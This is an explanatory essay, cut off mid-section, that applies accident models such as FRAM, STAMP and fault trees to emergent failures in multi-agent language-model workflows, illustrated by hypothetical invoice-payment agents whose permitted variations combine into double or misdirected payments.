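# Emergent failures from ordinary variability in multi-agent AI workflows

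## Accidents without a broken part

An emergent failure is a bad outcome that arises from the way the parts of a system interact, without a defect in any single part. Safety researchers developed the idea for aircraft, hospitals and power plants, where investigators sometimes find that every person and machine involved in an accident did what the designers expected. Emergent failures can also occur in agent workflows, in which two or more language-model agents carry out a task together, with their tools and any people involved, and use one another's outputs. Those outputs vary in timing and content from one run to the next. Variation that stays within what is acceptable for the activity is called ordinary variability. Resilience engineering, a branch of safety research that took shape in the early 2000s, holds that ordinary variability in several activities can coincide and cause an accident.

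In a hypothetical example of such an accident, three agents handle a company's supplier invoices. The first reads incoming mail and records the supplier, the amount and the bank account. Its instructions let it write the supplier's name in full or in short form. The second checks for duplicates by comparing the name and amount with the queue of invoices awaiting payment, and the bank account and amount with the list of payments already made. The third pays approved invoices at any time within two working days.

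On Monday a printer sends a bill, and on Tuesday it sends a reminder with the same bill attached. The first agent records the printer's name as "Harlow Printing Limited" on Monday and "Harlow Print" on Tuesday. The third agent has two days to pay and has not yet paid when the reminder arrives. The second agent therefore finds no matching name in the queue and no matching payment in the list, and it approves the bill again. By Thursday the company has paid twice, although every agent followed its instructions. The second agent would have found the duplicate if the names had matched or if the payment had gone out on Monday.

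### Agents and workflows

A large language model is a neural network trained on vast quantities of text to predict the next word or word fragment. A language-model agent combines such a model with software that lets it act. A guide from the Gradient Institute, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), lists the usual pieces of that software: programs that turn the model's text into actions, channels that feed observations back to it, access to outside tools, and some form of memory. Many agents run in a loop. The model writes a plan, then the software carries out an action and adds the result to the model's input for the next round.

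The point at which one agent's output becomes another agent's input is a hand-off, and the arrangement of the agents determines where the hand-offs fall. The invoice agents form a chain, with each output going to the next in line. In a second common arrangement, a central agent, the orchestrator, splits the task, assigns the pieces to specialised delegates and assembles what comes back. The delegates generally have no view of the whole task, so a poor split affects all of them. Agents can also work as a group of peers with nobody in charge and messages going in every direction. Reid and colleagues add a looser arrangement, in which each department of an organisation runs an agent with a standing job of its own and the agents exchange information only when their jobs touch. (They keep the word "workflow" for fixed pipelines of model calls; the wider sense takes in all of these arrangements.)

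Outputs vary for several reasons. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the software usually draws one at random, so identical inputs can lead to different texts and actions. Small changes in the phrasing or spelling of a request can also lead to very different results. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and as a long run approaches that limit, early instructions can lose their effect. A developer may also replace the model with a newer version. Reid and colleagues warn that such an update can change the behaviour of the whole set of agents, and they advise retesting any updated agent.

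Not all of this is ordinary variability. If an unusual spelling leads an agent to invent a figure, the output is outside any sensible limit. Reid and colleagues also describe "spiky" ability, in which a model does very well at one task and badly at a neighbouring one. They say explicitly that this is a consistent pattern, not a difference between attempts, so an agent that reliably misreads bar charts has a defect. Their guide dates from July 2025, and current models may misread and lose track less often than it suggests. Greater capability does not remove the variation from random drawing and model updates, since a more capable model can still word the same correct answer in two ways.

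### Three families of accident model

An accident model is a general account of how accidents happen, and it shapes what an investigator looks for. Bracco and Ivaldi (2023) sort these models into three families in *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide*.

The oldest family of accident models describes an accident as a chain of events. Herbert Heinrich, who studied workplace injuries in the 1930s, drew five dominoes: a worker's background, a personal fault, an unsafe act or condition, the accident, and the injury. In his model, removing one domino prevents the injury. The second family describes barriers with weaknesses. In James Reason's Swiss cheese model of 1990, each slice is a defence, such as a procedure or a protective device, and each hole is a weakness. Some holes come from mistakes at the front line and others from decisions that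 managers or designers made long before. An accident happens only when holes in every slice line up. The third family attributes accidents to interactions across a whole system, in which each element may be safe on its own.

Other writers put the domino and Swiss cheese models in one category. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (Wong and Pawlicki, 2025) classes both as chain-of-event models, and the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson argues at length in *Safety III* (2020) that the Swiss cheese model is the older domino model drawn differently. The resulting two-way division is more useful for the invoice case, because a fallen domino and a hole in the cheese both represent defects. An investigator using either model would have to find something defective, and would probably settle on the duplicate check.

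Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents, developed after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, falls between explaining accidents as chains of events and explaining them as interactions. Its two central ideas, as Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) describe them in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, are interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity is the potential for parts to affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can readily understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly changes others, which leaves operators little time to step in. Perrow concluded that systems with both properties will have accidents that no one can foresee or prevent. Dulac and colleagues find this too pessimistic and cite air traffic control, which keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake before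 it matters. They also note that Perrow concentrated on accidents that begin with several failures interacting. The invoice case does not begin with a failure, so Perrow's theory does not fully explain it.

Leveson's model, STAMP, treats safety as a control problem. According to Wong and Pawlicki's summary, each controller, human or automatic, needs a goal, the means to act, an accurate picture of the system, and feedback about its state. When control is inadequate, an accident can happen even if every component works. Leveson's example is an Airbus A320 accident at Warsaw involving the thrust reversers, in which the crew and the software both followed their instructions exactly.

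*Safety-III*, a later paper by Leveson on healthcare, describes another real case. A nurse did not give a patient a medication before surgery. The nurse had never given it in similar cases, and no harm had resulted, but this procedure was new to the hospital and required the drug. The usual conversation between physician and nurse did not cover the medication, the electronic record did not specify who was responsible for it, and everyone thought someone else was handling it. Each person followed established practice. The case is good evidence that sound parts can combine badly at a hand-off, but weaker evidence for the idea that variations coincide, because the surgery had changed and the habits around it had not.

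Resilience engineering belongs to the same third family but starts from everyday work rather than control. The psychologist Erik Hollnagel, one of its founders, studies how people usually get a job done under changing conditions and looks for the origin of accidents in those same practices. Analysts use his functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) to model a system as linked activities and examine how their variability combines.

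### Hollnagel's four principles

The method's first assumption, set out on its website in *The Four Basic Principles of the FRAM*, is that things go right and go wrong in basically the same way. An analyst who studies only breakdowns will therefore miss the ordinary work that produces both success and failure.

The second principle, approximate adjustment, is that people adapt their work to the time, staff and information they have, because working conditions never completely match the instructions. These resources are always limited, so the adaptation is approximate. This approximate adaptation is why work mostly succeeds and also why it occasionally fails.

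Hollnagel pairs this idea with the terms work-as-imagined and work-as-done. *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?* (Hollnagel, 2017) defines work-as-imagined as the assumptions people hold about how work should go. Work-as-done is how someone actually does it, in one case or routinely. The gap between the two tends to be hard to see when planners are far from the work and get little feedback. Hollnagel and Clay-Williams stress that the comparison does not make one right and the other wrong. In an agent workflow, the prompts, role descriptions and diagrams express work-as-imagined. The nearest thing to work-as-done is the trace, the recorded sequence of messages and actions in one run.

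The third principle is that some outcomes are emergent. The variability of a single activity is rarely large enough to cause an accident or even to count as a malfunction, but the variability of several may combine to produce a disproportionately large effect. The fourth principle, resonance, gives the method its name. In physics, resonance occurs when small pushes that match an object's natural frequency build up into large vibrations. Hollnagel holds that variations in several activities can similarly reinforce one another, until one activity varies far more than usual and the effect spreads.

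Leveson rejects all four. She argues that success and failure have different explanations, because a car's brakes stop it when they do not vary from their design and fail to stop it when they do. Brakes and engines do not make approximate adjustments, though people may. Emergent outcomes are often predictable, and engineers calculate and optimise one such outcome, the throughput of air traffic control. A sequence of events still leads to the loss, whatever happens inside a resonance. She adds that Hollnagel's two books on the subject do not use functional resonance to explain a single specific accident. Her brake example is fair for hardware but less convincing for work that calls for judgement, such as deciding whether two invoices are the same. The lack of examples is a more serious objection, because a theory of accidents should be able to explain specific ones.

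The second principle also needs care when applied to agents. In a passage that Leveson quotes, Hollnagel distinguishes functional resonance from stochastic resonance, a physical effect in which random noise strengthens a weak signal. He argues that people's behaviour is strongly regular, unlike random noise, because they adjust for a purpose and rely on a small number of recognisable shortcuts. A language-model agent varies partly because its software draws words at random rather than for a purpose. Other variations look more like shortcuts, such as a summary that gets shorter as the input fills up. How well resonance can be predicted in an agent workflow depends heavily on how much of the variation is regular, which has to be measured.

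### Three kinds of failure

The invoice case differs from two more familiar ways in which an agent workflow can go wrong.

| Kind of failure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Component failure | The cause lies in one part that worked outside its accepted limits. | A payment agent sends money to an account that appears nowhere on the invoice. |
| Fault cascade | One identifiable error spreads to later agents. | A forecasting agent misreads a sales figure, and a purchasing agent orders ten times too much material. |
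| Resonance failure | Several ordinary variations together produce a bad outcome, with no part outside its own limits. | Two permitted forms of a supplier's name and a permitted delay lead to a double payment. |

The cascade comes from an illustration by Reid and colleagues. A forecasting agent at an imaginary manufacturer misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K units". The purchasing agent accepts the figure and places rush orders at a premium, and the production planning agent receives the same inflated forecast. All three agents contribute to the loss, but it starts with one number that anyone with the chart could have recognised as wrong at the time.

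An experiment in which errors spread from agent to agent is evidence of fault cascades, but not of resonance failures. The usual test of a cause, correcting one output and running the task again, does not distinguish the two because it can prevent either kind of failure. A correct forecast would have prevented the surplus orders, and a consistent supplier name would have prevented the double payment. The two kinds differ in whether the output was acceptable when the agent produced it.

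When agents run on the same model, one awkward input can mislead all of them at once. Reid and colleagues call this monoculture collapse. Several parts then go outside their limits for the same reason, which engineers call a common-cause failure. From outside, it can look like resonance because many agents contribute to the outcome, but each of them has produced something unacceptable.

### Whether the limits were wrong

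A sceptic can reply that the invoice agents seemed sound only because somebody had set their limits badly. Leveson describes standard safety engineering as treating variability as a concern only when behaviour moves outside safe boundaries. On this view, the double payment proves that a boundary was in the wrong place, and the remedy is to forbid the short form of the name. Surfing Complexity's *safe by design* (2020), a blog post written during an MIT workshop on her methods, attributes to Leveson herself the similar view that accidents invariably result from design errors, and contrasts it with the outlook of many resilience engineers. Yet limits also matter to Hollnagel, who wants managers to keep the variability of work-as-done "within acceptable limits".

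No one could have found the right limit by looking at the first agent alone. Two forms of a name do no harm if the second agent searches by invoice number, or if the third pays at once. The permission is too loose only in relation to what the other two agents do, so a limit that would have prevented the loss is a limit on the combination of what the agents do. Leveson grants that the behaviour of two individuals may appear safe in isolation but be unsafe when they come together. She states the general rule in *Engineering a Safer World*, quoted in *System safety engineering* (2014): "Safety is a system property, not a component property".

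The sceptic's remedy of better limits is workable where two coinciding variations are enough to cause harm, but impractical where many must coincide. Suppose a workflow has ten activities, and each can turn out in three acceptable ways. A designer who sets limits part by part has thirty variants to judge, but approving each of them does not amount to approving all 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, combinations they can form. If accidents need only two variations to coincide, as in the invoice case, there are 45 pairs of activities with nine combinations each, and a patient team could check all 405. As more variations must coincide, the number of combinations to check climbs towards the full 59,049.

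The sceptic is right that after any accident, someone can write a new limit that some part would have crossed, and so reclassify any resonance failure as a component failure. If nobody wrote the limits down beforehand, it is just as easy to claim that no part failed, since almost any output can pass as normal. That claim can be checked only against limits set before the run.

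## How functional resonance analysis works

The functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) produces a diagram of linked activities, notes on how each activity's result tends to vary, and proposals for controlling that variation. Analysts use FRAM to study past accidents and to look for problems in systems that have not been built yet.

### From accident model to analysis method

Hollnagel began work on FRAM around 2000 and first described it in 2004, when it was called the Functional Resonance Accident Model. *Framing the FRAM* (Patriarca, Di Gravio and colleagues, 2020) traces the method's history in a review of 193 publications. Hollnagel co-wrote the review, and the six researchers who carried it out averaged more than eight years' experience with the method, so it is an insiders' account. It identifies a remark Hollnagel made in 1983 as an early form of the first principle, that success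 and failure arise in the same way.

Users of FRAM have met regularly since 2007. At the first meetings they concluded that it was a method rather than a model, and that it suited complex work in general as well as accidents. Hollnagel (2008), in *From FRAM (Functional Resonance Accident Model) to FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method)*, kept the initials but changed what they stood for. The method took its present form, with four principles and four steps, in a 2012 book. Some early analyses followed the 2004 version and rated eleven general working conditions that can affect how well people perform, whereas analysts now mostly rate the output of each activity.

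FRAM leaves the layout of the system open, with no fixed order of events and no hierarchy of levels. The new name also reflected a broader claim, set out in Hollnagel's (2018) practical guide, *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, that most methods impose a ready-made model of how systems work on the case, while FRAM assumes nothing about structure or causes. This claim is too strong, because the principles of approximate adjustment and resonance are themselves a view of how outcomes arise, and an analyst who accepts them will look for combinations of variability.

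### Describing the work

An analyst first decides what the model is for, which Hollnagel (2017) lists as step zero, and then names the functions. A function is an activity that produces a result, and its name is a verb phrase such as "to match the invoice to an order". A person, an organisation or a machine may carry it out. Hollnagel advises starting with four to six main functions, in any order, before describing any of them in detail.

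The analyst then describes each function by up to six aspects:

- Input: what starts the function, or what the function transforms.
- Output: the result, which may be an object, a piece of information or a decision.
- Precondition: something that must be true before the function can begin but does not itself start it.
- Resource: something the function needs or uses up while it runs.
- Control: whatever regulates the function, such as a plan, a rule or other people's expectations.
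- Time: a deadline, a duration or a required order.

Hollnagel teaches the method with the example of making instant noodles. The half-open lid is a precondition for pouring in boiling water, not an input, because it does not prompt anyone to pour. An analyst can leave out aspects that do not matter, but a model with only inputs and outputs is just a flow chart.

Two functions are coupled when the output of one is also an aspect of the other, so analysts do not draw the links directly. For example, "lid half open" couples opening the lid to pouring the water. Every input, resource or rule has to be the output of some function, and this requirement exposes activities that people take for granted. It could also make a model grow indefinitely, so Hollnagel divides functions into foreground and background. Foreground functions are those whose variation may affect the outcome. The analyst assumes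 that background functions stay constant during the activity and does not trace where their inputs come from. The division depends on the purpose of the study. Written instructions, for example, are constant while someone follows them but variable over several years of revisions.

### An invoice workflow with four agents

Suppose a company uses four agents to pay its suppliers. One reads each invoice, one matches it to an order, one assesses the risk of paying it, and one releases the money. All four run on the same language model. Finance managers set the tolerances, purchasing staff keep the file of approved suppliers, and a clerk reviews any invoice with a risk score of 50 or more out of 100. An invoice with no matching order automatically scores 100.

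| Foreground function | Input | Precondition | Resource | Control | Time | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To read the invoice (agent) | Invoice | – | Language model | Naming rule | – | Invoice record |
| To match the invoice to an order (agent) | Invoice record | – | Language model, supplier file, open orders | Amount tolerance | – | Match report |
| To assess the risk (agent) | Match report | – | Language model | Scoring rules | – | Risk score |
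| To release the payment (agent) | Risk score below 50, or clerk's approval | Match report | Language model, supplier file | – | Same-day deadline | Payment |
| To update the supplier file (purchasing staff) | New-supplier form | – | – | – | Three-day deadline | Supplier file |
| To review an invoice (clerk) | Risk score of 50 or more | – | Invoice | – | – | Clerk's approval |

Five background functions complete the model. The supplier sends the invoice. Purchasing staff place orders, which also produces the new-supplier forms. The managers set the rules, tolerances and deadlines. A provider runs the language model, and the accounts department records the payment.

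The second step is to describe how each output could vary. Hollnagel's simple scale has four values for timing (too early, on time, too late, not at all) and three for precision. A precise output meets the needs of the next function. An acceptable one is usable with some adjustment, and an imprecise one is incomplete, ambiguous or misleading, so the next function has to spend effort interpreting or checking it. The variation can come from inside the function, from its surroundings, or from the outputs it receives. For the risk agent, these sources would be the random sampling of words, the amount of text it has to process, and the wording of the match report.

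Hollnagel's default assumptions fit agents badly. In his guide, he treats people as varying quickly and widely, organisations as varying slowly but widely, and technology, including information technology, as stable unless there is reason to think otherwise. An analyst who kept to these defaults would mark all four agents as constant and study only the staff. But Hollnagel accepts that software can vary when its inner workings are too complicated for anyone to know fully. That describes a language model well, so the agents' functions should be classed as variable.

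### A wrong payment

The company has long bought from Tarn Fixings Ltd and has an open order with it for £5,000. On Monday the purchasing staff order £4,940 of goods from a different firm, Tarn Fixings (Northern) Ltd, and fill in a new-supplier form. Northern delivers fast, and its invoice arrives on Wednesday without an order number.

The reading agent records the supplier as "Tarn Fixings". The matching agent searches by name and amount, but the system lists orders only for suppliers already on file. The agent therefore finds one Tarn Fixings with one open order, for £60 more than the invoice. It accepts the order and reports that the supplier is on file and the amount agrees, without mentioning the difference. Partly because of this confident wording, the risk agent gives a score of 44, rather than the 53 it would have given if the report had mentioned the £60. The payment agent always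 takes bank details from the supplier file, a rule meant to stop fraudsters from diverting money with altered invoices. It pays £4,940 to Tarn Fixings Ltd, which is not owed the money. On Thursday the staff add Northern to the file.

The managers had set limits for all four variations before the workflow went live.

| Wednesday's variation | Limit set in advance | What would have happened without it |
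|---|---|---|
| The supplier's name lacks "(Northern)" | The agent may leave out legal endings and words in brackets | The full name fits no supplier on file, so the clerk reviews the invoice |
| A £5,000 order matches a £4,940 invoice | The agent may accept an order within 2 per cent of the invoice and word the report freely | The agent finds no order, so the clerk reviews the invoice |
| The risk score is 44 | The score must be within 10 points of the clerk's own, here 52 | The score is 50 or more, so the clerk sees the supplier's full name |
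| Northern is not yet on file | Staff have three working days to add a supplier | The agent finds Northern's order, which agrees to the penny |

Each of the four outputs was within its limit and necessary for the wrong payment, so this is a resonance failure. Basic FRAM cannot determine how often the four would coincide.

Hollnagel's scale rates precision by what the next function needs, whereas a limit is set in advance. By Hollnagel's standard, the record "Tarn Fixings" was imprecise on Wednesday because it could refer to either of two firms, even though the naming rule allowed it. On Friday the same record would have been usable, because the agent could by then have seen both firms and chosen the order with the exact amount. A poor rating is therefore not evidence that a component has failed. To distinguish resonance from component failure, an analyst has to record both the rating and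 the limit.

The deviation grew as it passed along the workflow, which is called amplification. A missing word led to the wrong order, which led to a payment to the wrong firm. With the original invoice, the clerk would probably have noticed "(Northern)" and could have damped the deviation, but the low score kept the invoice from reaching the clerk.

### One model, many instantiations

A FRAM model shows potential couplings, meaning all the ways in which one function might affect another, but it does not fix the order in which functions happen. An instantiation is one particular case, in which only some couplings operate and the functions happen in a definite order. On Wednesday the clerk's review did not take place, so its couplings did not operate. On a day when an invoice scores 60, they matter a great deal. The order can change too. Staff usually add a new supplier before its first invoice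 arrives, but Northern's invoice came first.

The third step is to look for resonance, which Hollnagel advises doing only in instantiations. The analyst can take an instantiation from the facts of a past accident, but has to imagine one for a future accident. The simple scale allows twelve descriptions of each output (four timings by three precisions), so the six foreground functions have 12<sup>6</sup>, or nearly three million, possible combinations. Many of them make no sense, but far too many remain for a team to discuss.

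One shortcut in the guide is to start with functions that have many couplings. In the invoice model, releasing the payment has six incoming couplings, matching has five, and reading the invoice and assessing the risk have three each. An analyst using the shortcut would be right to look at matching early, but would look first at payment, which contributed no variation of its own, and would leave the shortened name and the risk score until later.

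The language model is a resource for four functions, and treating it as background is reasonable when analyzing a single payment. Over a year, however, the provider may replace the model, which could in the same week change how the reading agent shortens names and how the risk agent responds to wording. A study of a full year would therefore treat the model as foreground. It would do the same with the tolerances if managers tend to relax them when invoices pile up.

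The fourth step is to choose ways to monitor or damp the variation. The company could put the difference between invoice and order in a fixed field of the match report, so that the risk score depends less on phrasing. It could have the matching agent check for pending new-supplier forms. It could also count how often a shortened name and an inexact amount occur together, which would give a warning before any money went to the wrong account. Requiring full names everywhere would have prevented this payment too, but it would send the clerk an extra invoice whenever a familiar supplier wrote its name slightly differently. Hollnagel also wants analysts to strengthen helpful variation, such as a reading agent sometimes adding an unrequested note about an odd-looking name.

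### Putting numbers on variability

The basic method uses words instead of numbers. *Combining Functional Resonance Analysis Method with Fuzzy Logic*, an account of an aircraft de-icing project at ÉTS, a Montreal engineering school, describes the method's scales as ordinal, meaning they rank outputs without measuring how far apart they are. Hollnagel says the method lacks numbers mainly because there is no generally accepted way to express variability numerically.

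Several researchers have tried to quantify variability in FRAM. *A Resilience Engineering approach for the evaluation of performance variability* (Macchi, 2011) develops a variability score that accounts for working conditions and for damping or amplification along each coupling. It applies the score to a warning system for low-flying aircraft in Germany. Fuzzy-logic versions of FRAM turn verbal ratings into degrees, so that an output can be partly late. Other researchers combine FRAM with Bayesian networks, which calculate how the probability of one state depends on others.

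*A Monte Carlo evolution of the Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (Patriarca, Di Gravio and Costantino, 2017) describes the best-known semi-quantitative version. A Monte Carlo simulation runs a model many times with randomly drawn values to see how the results vary. Here, each function's output has a range of possible timings and precisions with different probabilities, instead of one rating. The simulation combines a function's own variation with variation from upstream and allows for damping. After many runs, the analyst can see which functions and couplings most often have high combined scores. This ranks the critical functions and paths but does not give the probability of an accident. The analyst can repeat the exercise for different operating conditions. The paper demonstrates the method on runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway without permission.

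The ratings used in the simulation depend on the judgement of people who know the work. Patriarca and colleagues mention an earlier attempt to make such judgements less subjective through structured comparisons by experts, but the numbers are still expert opinion. Running the simulation a million times makes its averages more stable but doesn't make the ratings more accurate.

Converting ranks into numbers creates a further difficulty because the choice of numbers can change which problem appears more urgent. In a simplified score for the invoice workflow, "on time" counts as 1 and "too late" as 2, while "precise", "acceptable" and "imprecise" count as 1, 2 and 3. The score is timing multiplied by precision. A match report that is on time but imprecise scores 1 × 3 = 3, and a supplier file that is too late but of acceptable precision scores 2 × 2 = 4, so the file appears more urgent. If the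 analyst decides that "imprecise" should count as 5, the report scores 5 and the order reverses, although nobody has learned anything new about the workflow. An analyst can trust a ranking only if it stays the same under reasonable changes to the scale.

In an agent workflow, a developer can measure variability instead of relying on an expert's guess. For example, the developer can give the reading agent the same invoice a thousand times and count how often it drops "(Northern)". The developer can also measure the coupling by varying the wording of the match report and recording how far the risk score moves. Drawing each agent's variation independently would be a mistake when all four run on one model, because whatever makes one of them mishandle a name may affect the others.

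Patriarca and colleagues describe work that uses no scores, in which a program checks a FRAM model against safety requirements and looks for combinations of variability that violate them. In an air traffic example, the program showed that several small local variations had a large effect on the whole system. The technique has been limited to small models because it requires heavy computation. The invoice workflow is small enough, but someone would first have to write exact rules for how each output affects the next function, and it is uncertain what those rules should be for language models.

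### Whether anything resonates

In physics, resonance has an exact meaning. When a regular force pushes a simple oscillator such as a weight on a spring, the size of the resulting vibration is

A = (F/m) / √((ω₀² − ω²)² + (γω)²)

where F is the strength of the push, m the mass, ω the frequency of the pushing, ω₀ the natural frequency and γ the damping. With light damping, A rises steeply as ω approaches ω₀. An engineer can measure these quantities, calculate which frequencies are dangerous and design a bridge to avoid them.

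FRAM has no counterpart to this calculation. Hollnagel describes human variability in terms of frequency and amplitude, but he means only that performance can change quickly and by a lot. The invoice agents have no natural frequency, and repeated pushes did not build up over time, because a single invoice passed through the workflow once. Hollnagel defines functional resonance more formally as noticeable variability that can happen when several approximate adjustments coincide. Coincidence and coupling are enough to explain the wrong payment without the word "resonance".

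Some researchers have taken the term more literally. *Online public opinion evaluation through the functional resonance analysis method* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) presents functional resonance as the latest stage after mechanical and then stochastic resonance, and simulates how online public opinion develops, with data from the Chinese platforms Weibo and Baidu. Its equations are those of a neural network, which adds up weighted inputs and passes the total through an S-shaped curve. They contain no natural frequency either, so "resonance" in the simulation means a surge of opinion.

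Hollnagel replies that "resonance" was always an analogy. The guide introduces functional resonance "in analogy with" the physical kind, and uses the term instead of "coincidence" because people's adjustments are regular enough for an analyst to anticipate how they will combine. Bracco and Ivaldi compare functions to strings that vibrate around an ideal line and sometimes strengthen one another's vibrations. They defend the metaphor by where it directs an investigator's attention. The domino metaphor suggests looking for a sequence and the Swiss cheese metaphor for holes, while resonance suggests looking for harmless movements that add up to a harmful one. They do criticize the method's diagram, a flat web of hexagons in which position has no meaning and variability is not shown.

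This is a fair defence of the word as a reminder of what to look for. It does not show that investigators who use the metaphor find more than those who do not, and Bracco and Ivaldi call for more research on how metaphors and diagrams affect people's thinking. Hollnagel also describes resonant outcomes as "non-causal", which is more than an analogy can support. Each of Wednesday's four variations was a cause of the wrong payment in the everyday sense, because the payment would not have happened without it. The claim about regularity has more substance because developers can test it by measuring how agents vary. If the variation is irregular, "coincidence" is a more accurate word than "resonance".

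Published case studies partly answer Leveson's objection that Hollnagel's books do not explain any specific accident by functional resonance. Patriarca and colleagues list many FRAM analyses of real accidents, starting in 2006 with the loss of Alaska Airlines flight 261. Some are not clean examples, including flight 261, where a part broke. The threads of a nut in the tail mechanism failed and the crew lost control of the aircraft's pitch. The FRAM analysis described the human and organisational circumstances around that failure. Patriarca and colleagues also note that such studies very often rely on official accident reports instead of fresh observation of normal work. An investigator looking for faults may have left out the ordinary variation that a FRAM analyst most needs.

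### Reliability, validity and labour

A method is reliable if different analysts, or the same analyst at different times, reach similar results with it, and valid if those results are true of the system. In *Assessing the reliability and validity of an FRAM model*, Grabbe, Arifagic and Bengler (2022) found no formal test of FRAM's reliability or validity, nearly two decades after the method was introduced. Researchers had mostly asked experts whether a FRAM model looked right. They had at least compared analysts' results for several other safety methods, including STPA, which grew out of Leveson's work.

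Grabbe and colleagues then ran their own test, comparing the predictions of an existing FRAM model of one car overtaking another with what happened in a driving simulator. They used signal detection theory, which counts correct predictions, misses and false alarms. The model had limited predictive ability and did not carry over to changed conditions without adaptation. They also reported several weaknesses in their procedure and concluded that such tests are better for calibrating a FRAM model than for validating it. A test of one model of one manoeuvre cannot establish the value of the whole method, but it tested prediction directly, and the result gives little reason to trust an untested FRAM forecast for an agent workflow.

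The test did not measure whether separate teams would build the same model, and there are reasons to expect they would not. Grabbe and colleagues stress that the quality of the result depends directly on the experts involved. Hollnagel tells readers not to worry if their model of the noodles differs from the one in the guide, and holds that no single level of detail is correct. Patriarca and colleagues see no clear rule for where a model should stop, even with background functions, and they list better reproducibility as a task for future research.

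The method itself makes a model complete, as Hollnagel says it does, only in a narrow sense. The accompanying software checks that every aspect connects to another function. If an analyst treated the supplier file as a constant background resource, the invoice model would pass that check but omit the late update, without which the wrong payment could not have happened. Two competent analysts could easily disagree about whether to treat the file as constant.

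FRAM is also laborious. Analysts need access to the people who do the work, and more than half of the studies in the 2020 review used three or more kinds of source, such as interviews, observation and written procedures. Large models can become unreadable. Hollnagel wrote in his 2018 guide that analysts still had to search for resonance by hand. Bracco and Ivaldi cite a survey in which more than 60 per cent of safety practitioners neglected systemic models such as FRAM. Ease of use appeared as a reason for choosing a method in 54 per cent of the survey's answers, and validity in 27 per cent.

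Language models might do some of this work. Sujan, Slater and Crumpton (2025), in *How can large language models assist with a FRAM analysis?*, had Google's Bard draft an analysis of emergency CT scans in an English hospital. Bard's first list of eight functions left out moving the patient to the scanner. It added three functions when prompted, but many aspects still did not connect to any other function. Its account of variability focused on mistakes and broken rules and largely missed the trade-offs that interest FRAM analysts, such as a radiologist finishing a difficult report before looking at new requests. Bard is obsolete, and current models would probably do better. The focus on errors is the more important weakness, because a draft that lists only errors leaves out the ordinary variability that FRAM is meant to study.

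Traces should further reduce the effort needed to analyze agent workflows, since they record what each agent received and produced without the need for an interview. But they cover only part of the work. In the invoice case, the traces would contain the shortened name, the near match and the score of 44, but not the fact that a new-supplier form was still waiting in the purchasing office. An analyst would have to ask the staff about that.

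## Fault trees and functional resonance analysis compared

Fault-tree analysis starts from a possible accident and works backwards to the events that would cause it. It can also estimate the accident's probability, which FRAM in its basic form cannot. American aerospace and missile engineers introduced the method in the early 1960s. An early calculation gave NASA an unacceptably low probability of sending astronauts to the Moon and returning them safely, and the agency then avoided such estimates until the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The nuclear industry took up probabilistic methods after the Three Mile Island accident. The US nuclear regulator issued the *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), and NASA later published an updated version, the *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002).

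### From the accident back to its causes

The top event of a fault tree is the accident under study. Stamatelatos and colleagues advise analysts to define success first and then define the top event as a failure to achieve it. They warn that a surprising number of analyses have started from the wrong top event. For the workflow in which four agents and a clerk handle supplier invoices, a suitable top event is "the company pays a firm it does not owe".

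The analyst then looks for immediate causes, going back one small step at a time. If no water comes out of a tap, the immediate causes are that the tap is blocked or that no water is reaching it. An analyst who jumped straight to a burst main would leave out the blocked tap. Gates connect each event to its causes. Under an OR gate any one cause is enough, and under an AND gate all of them must occur. A combination gate requires a certain number of causes, such as two out of four. The branches end in basic events, which the analyst does not break down further, usually because no more detailed failure data are available.

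A wrong payment in the invoice workflow can have three immediate causes. The payment agent may use an account that is not in the supplier file, the file may hold the wrong account, or the match report may name the wrong firm and the clerk may fail to stop the invoice. The third cause needs an AND gate, with an OR gate under each of its two events. The probabilities in the table are invented for illustration. To keep the example simple, C or D alone always puts the wrong firm in the match report, and E or F alone always lets the invoice through.

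| Label | Basic event | Assumed probability per invoice |
|---|---|---|
| A | The payment agent uses an account that is not in the supplier file | 0.00001 |
| B | The supplier file holds the wrong account | 0.00001 |
| C | The matching agent accepts an order outside its tolerance | 0.001 |
| D | The reading agent records a name that breaks the naming rule | 0.001 |
| E | The risk agent gives a score more than 10 points too low | 0.01 |
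| F | The clerk approves the invoice by mistake | 0.01 |

In algebra, with addition for OR and multiplication for AND, the tree becomes

Top event = A + B + (C + D)(E + F) = A + B + CE + CF + DE + DF.

Each term on the right is a minimal cut set, a smallest set of basic events that together cause the top event. To estimate the top event's probability, the analyst multiplies the probabilities within each cut set and adds the products. Each of the six cut sets here has a probability of 0.00001, so the total is 0.00006, or six wrong payments in 100,000 invoices. Adding double-counts cases in which two cut sets occur together, but Stamatelatos and colleagues put the error at no more than about 10 per cent if the basic events have probabilities below 0.1.

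Multiplying probabilities is valid only for independent events, and a common-cause failure makes events dependent. In the handbook's example, three components each fail once in a thousand times. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in a billion. If one failure in a hundred has a cause that also disables the other two, all three fail together once in 100,000, which is 10,000 times as often. Wong and Pawlicki describe the same problem in radiotherapy. A hospital can have a second physicist check each treatment plan, but in an overly busy clinic both physicists may be short of time and miss the same item.

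The agents in the invoice workflow share a language model. Suppose that one in ten of the invoices that mislead the reading or matching agent also misleads the risk agent. The probabilities of CE and DE then rise tenfold, and the total rises from six to 24 wrong payments per 100,000 invoices. Those two cut sets account for 20 of the 24, so the company would do best to start with the risk agent. Such concentration is normal; according to the handbook, fewer than a fifth of the basic events contributed more than 90 per cent of the probability in many past analyses.

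### Four small deviations

A basic event either happens or does not, whereas an agent's output can also be slightly off. To see how much this matters, suppose that in a simplified version of the workflow each agent's output has a deviation score, which is positive when the output leans towards paying. Each score follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the managers have set a limit of 3 for each agent. The payment goes wrong if the four scores add up to more than 6. These figures are also constructed, not measured on real agents.

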